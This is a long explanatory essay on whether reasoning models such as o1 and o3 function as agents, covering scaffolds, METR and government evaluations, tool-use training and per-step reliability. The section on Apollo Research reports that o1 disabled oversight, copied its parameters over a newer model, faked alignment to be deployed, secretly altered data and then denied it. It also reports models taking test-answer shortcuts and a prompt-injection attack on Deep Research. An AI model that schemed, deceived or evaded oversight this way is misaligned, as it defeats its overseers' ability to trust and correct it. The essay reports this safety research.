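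The same models had improved a lot on questions they could answer in a single call. On 97 multiple-choice questions based on OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training beat GPT-4o by 21 percentage points. OpenAI warned against reading much into this result because the interview questions represent about an hour of work, while real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

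OpenAI rated both models "low" for autonomy, and gave the full o1 the same rating in December. To be rated "medium", the models would have had to make more progress towards copying themselves out of OpenAI's control, improving themselves or acquiring resources. A system could meet most of the definitions of an agent and still be rated "low", so the rating does not settle whether the models were agents.

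The security exercises in the system cards gave the models up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. o1-preview and o1-mini often started with a reasonable plan and corrected mistakes in their code, but they sometimes stuck with a strategy that had failed. This is surprising because OpenAI had trained them to change their approach when one failed. Perhaps they learned to do this when their own reasoning failed, and the habit only partly carried over to failures reported by a machine. The full o1 did no better than o1-preview on these exercises. In December, OpenAI reported that o1 completed 13% of the college-level challenges, compared with 25% for o1-preview, and attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

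Results were erratic on two routine browser tasks from laboratory work. o1-preview found a record in a public database in all ten attempts with one scaffold and never with another. o1-mini placed an order with a supplier in all ten attempts with the second scaffold and never with the first. There was only one task of each kind, so the results are weak evidence of the models' general ability, but they do show that a score of zero may reflect the scaffold.

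### METR's two scaffolds

METR assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It runs them as agents on tasks in software engineering, security, machine learning and general research. In an earlier test of GPT-4o, METR used 77 tasks in 30 families. Each task took people between a few minutes and several hours.

METR had access to o1-preview for only about a week before its release. According to the September system card, o1-preview and o1-mini struggled to use tools in a basic scaffold and to respond appropriately to feedback from the environment. But they seemed better than publicly available models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

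METR then built a scaffold around these strengths, in which o1-preview and o1-mini advised other models. In the online shop example, o1 might point out that the settings file could contain a tax rate, and another model would write the command to open it. The combined agents roughly matched the best result for a public model at the time, which came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's standard scaffold.

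o1 contributed most when another model interacted with the environment, which is some of the most direct evidence for the component claim. But METR judged that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations of o1-preview, and that more computing power or a little fine-tuning would probably improve the results.

On a separate set of seven difficult AI research tasks, the adapted o1-preview agent made non-trivial progress on two. It scored somewhat below the best public model, but slow responses from OpenAI's servers made the comparison imprecise.

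METR repeated the exercise with an early version of the full o1, and OpenAI summarised the results in its December card. In the basic scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having the agent choose from six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the basic scaffold, and its average score was about the same as that of people given up to two hours per task.

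The two-hour figure means that o1 did about as well on average as people with a two-hour limit, who complete most short tasks and fail or only partly complete many long ones. An agent could reach the same average by doing quite different tasks well. METR did not find that o1 could reliably finish any task that takes a person two hours, and o1 did not necessarily work for two hours.

The two-hour figure also measures something different from the 50% time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines that horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than o1, at about 50 minutes, and later models had much longer horizons. Because the measures differ, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower figure does not mean that agents had got worse.

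### What the gap between the scaffolds shows

METR changed the software around o1 and kept the model the same, so the gain came from the scaffold. The scaffold could have helped in at least two ways.

One way better agent software could improve o1's results is by removing obstacles that had little to do with the model's ability. METR did not know which formats for tool calls OpenAI had used in training. It estimated that even in the adapted scaffold, about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 attempts and 42 of these failures are spurious. If better software fixed half of the 42, and the agent then completed those tasks, its successes would rise from 40 to 61. The actual gain could be much smaller, since spurious failures can still be hard to fix, and an agent that gets past a badly formatted command may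 fail at the next step because it lacks the ability to complete it.

The other is by adding to o1's ability. An agent that considers six options at each step is more likely to find a good one than an agent that takes the first one it writes. OpenAI used a similar method at the programming Olympiad, where software sampled many programs and picked the best, but here the selection happens during the task. An engineer can reasonably say that the improved agent is more capable than o1, just as a committee may decide better than its members do alone.

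METR's results do not show how much each effect contributed. Either way, they are evidence against the strong claim that o1 already had everything an agent needs except a connection to the world. A basic scaffold provided that connection, and o1 still did worse than a model that had not been trained to reason at length. The results also suggest that o1 could act to some degree, since a small amount of work on the scaffold produced substantial gains, which would be hard to explain if the model could not use what it observed.

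The adaptations METR made for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models. Scaffold changes also affected models differently in PaperBench, a later OpenAI test in which agents try to replicate research papers. The Decoder reported that a modified scaffold, which made models use all their available time and work in small steps, raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21% to 16.1%. Sonnet beat o1 in the original scaffold and lost to it in the modified one, so neither result establishes which model is the better agent in general.

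o1 did nearly twice as well on PaperBench when the scaffold was changed to stop it from finishing early. The scaffold imposed this persistence, so it belonged to the system as a whole, though o1 still had to use the extra time productively.

By February 2025, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* had placed V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy tasks. Both o1 and the October version of Sonnet ranked higher, so Anthropic had reached roughly o1's level without a reasoning model.

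### The joint test by two governments

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested o1 together shortly before its full release in December 2024, each with its own tasks. They used a simple ReAct-style loop and ran the model's commands in an isolated environment (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and programs for creating and editing files.

The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran trial tasks, read the records, adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They then ran the full set, found remaining problems and repeated the process. The results are therefore for a partly adapted agent, and the institutes noted that a version of o1 more optimised for tool use might do better.

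The American institute's machine learning tests compared o1 and GPT-4o as agents, which question-and-answer results cannot do. The agent attempted nine tasks from a benchmark called MLAgentBench, each a machine learning problem such as classifying images of marine wildlife. The institute scored its solutions on a scale where 0% was a simple starting solution and 100% was the best human result or, if there was none, the highest possible score. Over ten attempts at each task, o1 averaged 48% and GPT-4o 24%. If GPT-4o is a fair stand-in for o1 without its reasoning training, that training roughly doubled the score.

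It may not be a fair stand-in, since OpenAI has not said which model it started from. In the same results, scores also rose between versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from an average of 30% for the June version to 49% for the October version, slightly above o1. o1-preview also averaged 49%. Counting only the best of ten attempts at each task, o1 came first with 81%, against 78% for o1-preview and about 73% for the newer Sonnet. The differences among these three are small relative to the uncertainty in the scores, but they suggest that o1 could find good solutions, though not consistently.

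o1 did not control how long it worked, either. An attempt ended after 100 messages or two hours of running tools. If the agent tried to submit its solution before it had used 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool time, the submission tool returned an error. After that, the tool encouraged it to keep working, and it had to call a separate tool to leave. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it makes the test a poor measure of whether o1 would have persisted on its own.

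The British institute tested software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. On the software tasks, o1 succeeded in 50% of attempts and the newer Sonnet in 67%. On machine learning tasks that take an expert an hour or more, each scored 2%. In general reasoning, o1 scored 57% and o1-preview 58%, the highest result. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between tasks.

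| What the agent had to do | o1 | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the hardest of a set of questions that involve web browsing | 26% | 21% | 12% |
| Find information in stored copies of websites and papers | 73% | 54% | 41% |
| Work out what rule a function uses to return true or false | 84% | 82% | 51% |
| Repair harder faults on Linux machines | 35% | 36% | 34% |
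| Build a simple web interface for a program | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the mistake in a record of another agent's actions | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Use tools that may be faulty, and give a correct answer anyway | 24% | 73% | 72% |

o1 did best on tasks that involve gathering facts and drawing conclusions from them. These were real agent tasks, with tools and observations, so its strength was not confined to single calls. The first row is based on only 26 questions, however, and the uncertainty there is large.

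The last row is the most troubling for o1 as an agent, because an agent that trusts a broken tool will act on false observations. There, o1 gave a correct answer only about a third as often as the other two models. The tool-calling problems in the early version of o1 are a more likely explanation than its training to reason from a reliable prompt, since OpenAI trained o1-preview in much the same way and it did as well as Sonnet. The institutes did not test this explanation. They also did not read every record on the shorter tasks, and they warned that small formatting errors could have turned some correct solutions into failures.

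o1-preview's 80% at finding another agent's mistake fits what METR had seen of it as an adviser. With only five variants of the task, this is suggestive at best, and the full o1 did not share the strength.

In the security tests, o1 solved 45% of a public set of 40 challenges in at least one of ten attempts, ten percentage points more than the best comparison model. It trailed on the British set, where it solved 79% of the easier of two groups of challenges, compared with 90% for the best comparison model.

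The institutes cautioned that these results did not reliably rank the models. They mostly gave each model the same number of messages and attempts without adjusting for cost, even though a reasoning model can use far more computation per message. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a human expert would have cost, so all the models might have done better with more resources.

### Why better reasoning did not carry over

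A reasoning model was clearly behind on another benchmark, *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published results with the original code and data. Its first experiments compared AutoGPT, the general-purpose program from 2023, with a purpose-built scaffold called CORE-Agent. The best agent ran on one of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and scored 21% on the hardest tasks.

o1-mini later scored 24%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 38%. Gulati, in *Reasons inference scaling models like OpenAI o1 might not benefit Agents*, relays these figures from an article and summarises its two explanations. "Inference scaling" here means improving a model's answers by having it do more computing when it answers.

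The article's explanation based on prompting is that developers had tuned their agents for ordinary models, and reasoning models need different instructions. Elsewhere, Gulati makes the related point that OpenAI had trained o1 to reason in its own way and discouraged users from telling it how, so the model could behave strangely in a scaffold that prescribed each step of the reasoning. ReAct-style prompts often do this by telling the model when to think and when to act.

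The training-based explanation is that developers had not yet trained these models with reinforcement learning in environments that give feedback, such as running code or searching the web. If so, the models would use tools no better than the underlying model did before it learned to reason.

Both explanations have some support. If prompting is the main problem, developers can fix it without changing the model, and the gains from tailored scaffolds at METR and on PaperBench suggest that they often could. If training is the main problem, tailored scaffolds will help only up to a point. OpenAI's statement that it had not trained o1-preview on tools for running code fits the training explanation, as does the trouble METR saw with feedback.

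o1 and o1-preview were so far ahead of GPT-4o on MLAgentBench that reasoning training probably helped agents. The results are still compatible with the narrower claim about tool skill, because a model that reasons well can choose a better machine learning method even if it is no better at typing commands. Researchers later studied another possibility, overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning when it should act and look at the result.

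The comparison on CORE-Bench is also limited because it involved o1-mini rather than the full o1. Low scores on this benchmark also call for some caution. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, a much later Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, did far better in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, than in CORE-Agent. The maintainers also corrected some grading errors, and then declared the benchmark solved. The Opus 4.5 result isn't direct evidence about o1-mini, but it shows that CORE-Agent could hold back a capable model.

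### Goals supplied by the prompt

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied what o1 would do to reach a goal. It focused on scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the model's developers or users.

In a typical test, a prompt gave the model a role and a goal and told it to carry out a task on a command line. While working, the model read a file showing that its developers wanted something else. It could adopt the developers' goal, pursue its assigned goal openly, or pretend to comply. The prompts that OpenAI published in September are forceful, telling the model that nothing else matters, that it should achieve its goal "at all cost", and that it should repeat the goal at every step.

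In one case, o1-preview played a city-planning system with the goal of maximising economic growth. It read that the company would deploy it only if it favoured sustainability during testing. It chose the sustainable plan and wrote that this would get it deployed so that it could then work towards growth. In another, its goal was to maximise the number of transactions flagged as fraudulent. One transaction had an estimated fraud probability of 86%, below the 95% needed to flag it, so the model changed the figure in the file to 96%.

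The December card gives rates for several models. The last column shows o1's rates when the prompt stated the goal but did not tell the model to pursue it strongly.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, without the strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable what it took to be its oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | under 1% |
| Tried to copy what it took to be its own parameters over a newer model | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
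| Secretly changed data to suit its goal | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

After o1 had changed data, Apollo asked it what it had done. OpenAI reports that o1 denied the action or made up an explanation in 99% of these cases, and in 95% when it had not been given the strong instruction.

These tests can't show that o1 had goals of its own. Every condition included a goal written by the testers, and the weaker prompt only removed the emphasis. That change cut data manipulation from 19% to 6%, which suggests that much of the behaviour was obedience to a forceful instruction. A sceptic could also argue that the scenarios resemble stories about rogue AI, and that the model may have continued the story. Apollo could not read o1's hidden chain of thought to check, so it relied on short summaries that it prompted the model to write.

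But the origin of the goal matters less for agency than for blame, because none of the six tests requires a system to invent its own goal. Agency depends on what the system does with the goal. The testers did not tell o1 to edit the data or disable anything. It found those steps itself, using information it came across during the task.

One of Apollo's experiments also comes close to the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in what the model learned about its situation. In the first, developers were evaluating the model and would deploy it only if it followed their goal. In the second, they had already deployed it with little oversight, so the same action had different consequences. In 37% of the scenarios, o1 followed the developers' goal in the first version and its own in the second. However, as with the mouse described in a prompt,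 o1 read about the difference rather than discovering it by trial and error.

The comparison with GPT-4o suggests that some of this behavior came from the model. GPT-4o did none of the three things in the table, so giving a model a goal and running it in a loop was not enough to produce them. Better reasoning may explain the difference, since scheming requires recognizing the conflict and working out that deception would help. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that o1 had a stronger drive to achieve the goal.

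In OpenAI's security test, the testers also supplied the goal and the agent loop, and o1-preview found the way around the broken target machine. Evaluators could not have predicted such a method from the prompt, and they might not have found it by questioning the model in a chat window.

Apollo thought o1's scheming was unlikely to lead to catastrophe because o1 did not appear capable enough as an agent. It still recommended that developers monitor the chain of thought for scheming when using such models as agents in high-stakes work like automated AI research.

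## Training reasoning models to act, 2025

On 2 February 2025, two months after the full o1, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, o1's successor, which OpenAI had optimised for browsing and data analysis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained the model on tasks that required a web browser and Python, with "the same reinforcement learning methods behind OpenAI o1". This training gave the model practice with tools, which o1-preview had lacked.

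Isa Fulford, one of the research leads, told IT Brief Australia that her team had seen the methods succeed and wondered whether they would work on tasks closer to people's daily lives and jobs. For the first demonstration, the team only prompted existing models, according to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, an investor's account. The team then had to create training tasks and build tools for the model to use during training. It began with an agent that only reads, partly because this raises fewer safety problems than an agent that changes things.

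Grading was harder than in mathematics because no simple program can measure whether a research report is good. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes some tasks with a reference answer and other, open-ended tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria. A reasoning model graded the responses, whereas DeepSeek had avoided neural graders for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks.

Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, while o1 scored 9.1%. The gap is weak evidence of the training's effect, because Deep Research also had a browser, Python and a newer underlying model. On GAIA, whose questions call for browsing and other tools, its lead over the best earlier system was much smaller, 67.4% to 63.6%.

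OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. It had trained both through reinforcement learning to use tools and "to reason about when to use them" (OpenAI, 2025). When asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, the models can search for utility data, write a forecast in Python, draw a graph and search again if the first results are not enough. Their system card describes them using tools within their chain of thought, for example to crop an image. OpenAI also tested o3 on SWE-bench without a scaffold built specially for the model, whereas it had tested o1-preview with one that fixed the order of the steps.

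### One training episode

OpenAI has not published its training procedure in detail, but the basic pattern of such an episode is well known. Suppose an engineer turns the online shop's failing test into a training task. The model receives the function, the test, the test's output and a tool that opens files. It has to name the cause of the failure, and the reference answer is the tax rate. The token counts below are invented.

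| Order | What enters the text | Who produces it | Tokens | Counts in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task and a description of the tool | Training software | 400 | No |
| 2 | A thought: rounding cannot explain a gap of 2.40, so another file may change the total | Model | 200 | Yes |
| 3 | A request to open the settings file | Model | 20 | Yes |
| 4 | The contents of the settings file | Environment | 600 | No |
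| 5 | A thought: 8% on top of 29.97 gives 32.37, which matches | Model | 120 | Yes |
| 6 | The answer: the tax rate | Model | 10 | Yes |

After row 3, the software stops generating tokens, opens the file and appends its contents to the text. The model does nothing during this pause. It then continues from the longer text, and its next thought can depend on a fact that was in neither the prompt nor its parameters. After it answers, a grader gives the whole episode a reward of 1 or 0. As in R1-Zero's training, the software compares several attempts at the same task before adjusting the parameters.

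The update usually skips the observation in row 4, for a mathematical reason. Let *h*ₜ be the text before turn *t*, *a*ₜ what the model writes in that turn, and *o*ₜ the observation that follows. With π for the model's policy and θ for its parameters, the probability of the whole episode is

*P*(episode) = ∏ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, θ) × ∏ *P*(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Training needs to know how the logarithm of this probability changes with θ. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and the second sum drops out because the contents of the settings file do not depend on the model's parameters:

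∇ log *P*(episode) = ∑ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, θ).

The software multiplies this sum by the episode's advantage. Engineers apply a mask that weights each token the model wrote by 1 and every other token by 0.

Without the mask, a successful episode would make the model more likely to write the 600 tokens of the settings file itself, which would train it to make up observations. A failed episode would teach it to expect something other than what the file contained. With the mask, the observation still affects learning because it is part of the context for rows 5 and 6, so the model learns what to do after it reads a tax rate of 8%.

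### Credit and cost over many turns

The reward at the end has to cover every decision in the episode. Suppose the software runs the shop task four times:

- In the first episode, the model opens the settings file and answers correctly.
- In the second, it opens a file of delivery charges, finds nothing useful, then opens the settings file and answers correctly.
- In the third, it blames rounding without opening anything.
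- In the fourth, it opens the delivery file and wrongly blames that.

DeepSeek's formula gives the first two episodes an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Opening the delivery file gets +1 once and −1 once, so the two roughly cancel. Opening the settings file occurs only in the successful episodes, so it becomes more probable. The formula doesn't favour the first episode over the second unless the engineers also discount later rewards or penalise each tool call.

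This averaging works less well as episodes get longer, because each result depends on more decisions. Successes also become rarer. If a task needs 10 correct decisions and the model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, a group of 16 episodes has about an 84% chance of containing at least one success. With 30 decisions, that chance falls to about 2%.

A model can also earn the reward through a shortcut. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini with browsing, the models sometimes found the exact answers to test questions online. The company blocked some websites, had another reasoning model examine every attempt, and counted the suspicious ones as wrong. If such a shortcut went unnoticed during training, the model would become more likely to use it.

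Training with tool calls raises practical problems that training on mathematics problems does not. If each of the roughly 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training had involved five tool calls of two seconds each, the tools alone would have run for more than 600 days in total. Engineers can run many calls in parallel, but each episode then needs its own clean copy of the environment so that edits in one do not affect the others. On the live web, the same search may also return different pages from one week to the next, so the model's reward can change even if its behaviour does not.

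### An open example

*Agent Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for training a small model to use one tool, a search engine. It contrasts a workflow such as ReAct, in which an outside prompt sets the pattern of thoughts and actions, with an "agent model" that has learned the pattern. According to a footnote, a reasoning model inside a workflow also decides when to act. But it decides only from the text so far, whereas training has shaped the agent model's choices according to whether they led to a completed task.

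Their model writes three kinds of passage (thoughts, actions and answers), each beginning with its own marker. After an action, software runs the search and adds the result. The cycle ends when the model starts an answer. If the model reaches a limit on actions or length first, the software inserts the answer marker, and the model must answer with the information it has.

The researchers started from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that had learned reasoning from R1's outputs. A larger model generated the training examples by answering HotpotQA questions with and without a local Wikipedia search. The full training had five stages.

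1. When to act: the model compares 1,500 pairs of attempts that begin identically, after which one may search and the other may not. It learns to prefer the one that ends correctly.
2. How to act: it imitates 5,000 attempts with searches and 1,000 without, with the observations masked.
3. What to expect: it trains on the same mix without the mask, so it also learns to predict search results.
4. Simulated practice: in reinforcement learning, it writes both the searches and the results.
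5. Real practice: reinforcement learning continues with the actual search engine.

The first stage uses a contrastive loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

*L* = −log σ(*P*₁ − *P*₂).

*P*₁ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred attempt, *P*₂ is the same for the other attempt, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.31 whether *P*₁ and *P*₂ are −0.5 and −1.5 or −3 and −4, even though the model is much less likely to write either attempt in the second case. Zhang and colleagues saw both probabilities fall together, and added a second term that rewards a high *P*₁.

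They tested the results on six sets of factual questions. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| System | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no search | 11.8% |
| Starting model with ReAct prompting | 15.2% |
| Ordinary Qwen model of similar size with ReAct prompting | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with real searches, no imitation stages | 23.7% |
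| Stages 1 and 2 | 32.0% |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 31.3% |
| Stages 1 to 3, then simulated practice only | 31.7% |
| All five stages | 33.4% |
| Stages 1 and 2, then real practice only | 33.9% |

Training more than doubled the prompted workflow's score. The trained versions also stayed fairly accurate on attempts with five actions, while the starting model with ReAct succeeded mainly when one or two actions were enough. This supports the training explanation for o1's weak results in agent loops. So does the third row, where a model without reasoning training used search better than one with it, though the two Qwen models may differ in other ways.

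The results are weaker evidence that it matters what decides when to act, because Zhang and colleagues trained the agent models on thousands of similar questions but only prompted the ReAct systems. A fairer comparison would also fine-tune a model on the same questions to follow the ReAct pattern. Fine-tuning on that pattern helped PaLM considerably in 2022. Imitation accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain over ReAct prompting, and reinforcement learning for the rest.

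Simulated practice was meant to save money, and in the five-stage version only the last 16 of 96 reinforcement learning steps used the real search engine. Simulated practice alone added 0.4 points. A small gain is roughly what one would expect, since search results the model makes up contain no new facts about the world, although they may still give it practice at deciding when to search. Differences of a point or two could also be noise.

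The full DeepSeek-R1, with about 670 billion parameters, scored 49.5% without searching. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score to memorised facts and report that R1 did very badly on new questions.

### What moved into the model and what did not

In 2023, an outer program or a detailed prompt often determined when to use a tool, which tool to use and with what input, and when to stop and answer. By 2025, reasoning models were being trained to make these decisions themselves. BabyAGI's script spread its planning over separate model calls, whereas o3 can do this kind of planning in one chain of thought and revise the plan after each result.

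The scaffold still carries out the actions. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a user asks o4-mini for the temperature in Paris. The model writes a request with the city's coordinates, but the request has no effect until the developer's code contacts a weather service and returns the figure.

Permissions are also set largely outside the model, and they matter more once it reads text from strangers. A web page can contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's tests with images, such an attack put a random location into Deep Research's answer in 18.5% of attempts before extra safety training and other protections, and in 2.6% afterwards. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 attempts. OpenAI also prevented the model from constructing arbitrary web addresses, so a successful attack could not send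 out a user's password inside one. The model's Python tool had no internet access.

Developers set some permissions only through instructions in the prompt. OpenAI's *Model guidance*, which covers the 2026 model GPT-5.6, advises developers to let the model edit files and run tests within the task, but to require confirmation before purchases, destructive actions or changes to outside systems. Unlike a blocked network connection, these instructions work only if the model follows them.

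The scaffold also handles limits and restarts. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model that uses up its token allowance may stop before it has written anything the user can see. The scaffold then has to detect this and determine whether to retry with a larger allowance.

The division between model and scaffold has continued to shift. GPT-5.6 can write a short JavaScript program that calls several tools and filters their results without returning to the model after each call. In doing so, the model writes part of its own scaffold. OpenAI recommends ordinary tool calls when each result may change the next decision or when an action needs approval.

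### The tests of agency again

With tools enabled, o3 passes three tests that o1, in a single call, failed or mostly failed. It takes in outside information while it works, its searches determine what it reads next, and it keeps acting after its first output until it finishes the task. It chooses its actions as well as its thoughts.

To pass the outside-environment test, a system must also be able to affect something. Deep Research passes this part only weakly, because it mostly reads. What o3 can affect depends on the functions a developer connects to it. o3 can pass the feedback test and still run for less time than o1 sometimes spent thinking, since OpenAI wrote that o3 typically answers in under a minute.

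o1 in a scaffold had already passed these tests, and o3 without tools fails them just as o1 did. They therefore do not register the main change of 2025, which was that the model had practised for the loop before anyone put it in one. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test comes closer. If the search engine in training had returned useless pages, the same training would presumably have produced a model that searched less. In a training episode without tools, the model's actions have no outside effects to adapt to. This makes the component claim harder to maintain in its simplest form, because the component's training now covers much of the agent's behaviour, though the model still cannot open a file by itself.

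### Keeping a line of thought, 2025 to 2026

A tool call interrupts the chain of thought, and the model can resume it only if its earlier reasoning is still in the context. For o3 and o4-mini, developers had to send the reasoning back along with the tool result. OpenAI found that this improved results on SWE-bench by about 3%. When the user sent a new message, the system discarded the old reasoning.

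*Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a similar arrangement for Claude. The model pauses its response when it calls a tool and resumes it when the result arrives, so a long series of calls counts as one turn. Most current Claude models can also think between calls, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking.

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates interleaved thinking with a user who asks what 150 units at $50 each would bring in and how that compares with average monthly revenue. Without interleaved thinking, Claude plans both steps at the start, calls a calculator, queries a database and answers without thinking again. With it, Claude thinks after the calculator returns 7,500 and again after the database returns 5,200, then works out that the first figure is 44% higher. Claude makes the same two calls either way, but interleaving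 would matter more if the database returned an error or an implausible number.

By 2026, AI companies had begun letting models keep their reasoning for longer. GPT-5.6 can use its reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while earlier OpenAI models use only reasoning from the current turn by default. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models also keep thinking from previous turns. If the shop's programmer returns after an hour and asks why the agent changed the test, such a model may still have the reasoning that led to the edit, whereas an older model would have to reconstruct it from the edit and the conversation. But the reasoning takes up space in the context window, and OpenAI advises developers to drop it when no longer relevant.

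This continuity still depends on the scaffold. Developers who manage the conversation history themselves have to return the reasoning unchanged, usually in encrypted form. For some newer models, Anthropic rejects a request if the developer has altered earlier messages but kept the thinking that followed them. The developer can drop that thinking, but the model may then write many more tokens, perhaps because it has to repeat the reasoning. Switching models mid-task can have the same effect, since some Claude models cannot read one another's reasoning.

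## What more thinking adds to an agent, 2025 to 2026

Someone who holds the component claim can argue that, even in reasoning models trained with tools, thinking only improves each step inside the loop. Researchers can test this by varying how much a model thinks while keeping the tasks and tools the same. But even a small improvement in each step can have a large effect on a long task.

### How a better step lengthens a run

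Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and any error ruins the task. It then completes a task of *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% increases its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this formula for the length of the task. The success rate falls to *s* after about *H* steps, where

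*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | about 6,930 |

When errors are rare, the last column is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can run about ten times as long. If thinking raises per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9%, the programmer from the online shop can leave the agent alone for far longer without any change to the loop. A component that improves only the individual steps can therefore make the whole system more autonomous.

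The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration. In practice, errors tend to cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it completes 100 steps without an error 57% of the time, instead of the 37% the formula gives.

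Recovering from errors matters even more. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time (ignoring the extra steps that the repairs take). Thinking could help an agent make fewer errors and catch more of the ones it makes.

In practice, agents can recover from errors. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs. On two benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded, so a failed call did not always ruin the task. Runs in which the agent repaired a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and errors may be easier to repair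 on easy tasks.

### Counting steps with and without thinking

Sinha and colleagues measured how reliably models carry out a plan by giving them a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. The model then receives some of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. Each lookup and addition counts as one step. The experimenters can lengthen the task by giving more words per turn or adding turns.

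They first searched for the largest number of words that a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and other large models, answering directly | about 6 at most |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

The fairest comparison is between V3 and R1, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. If errors were independent, an 80% chance of completing six steps correctly would mean one error in about 27 steps. The same chance over 100 steps would mean one in about 450, and GPT-5's result would mean one in about 9,800.

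These are still single calls. GPT-5's 2,176 steps are one long stretch of thinking, during which the model could receive no unexpected input from outside. The order of the additions also doesn't matter, so a model could in principle do many of them in parallel, which it could not do with a series of real actions. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

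Their experiment with many turns is closer to an agent loop. Each turn contained one word, and the models answered without thinking. All but the smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, yet the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have done so 86% of the time, but its accuracy fell as the task went on.

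The fall could come from the longer context or from the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length explains part of the fall. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a run of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

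Qwen models with thinking switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the likely continuation. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since the software had removed their earlier thinking from the context and their new thinking did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models that do not use thinking. If the second explanation is right, the newer practice of keeping a model's reasoning from turn to turn might bring back some of the problem.

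Here, thinking raises *p* at each step and also stops it from falling after an error. The second effect matters a good deal for an agent meant to run without a person correcting its mistakes.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

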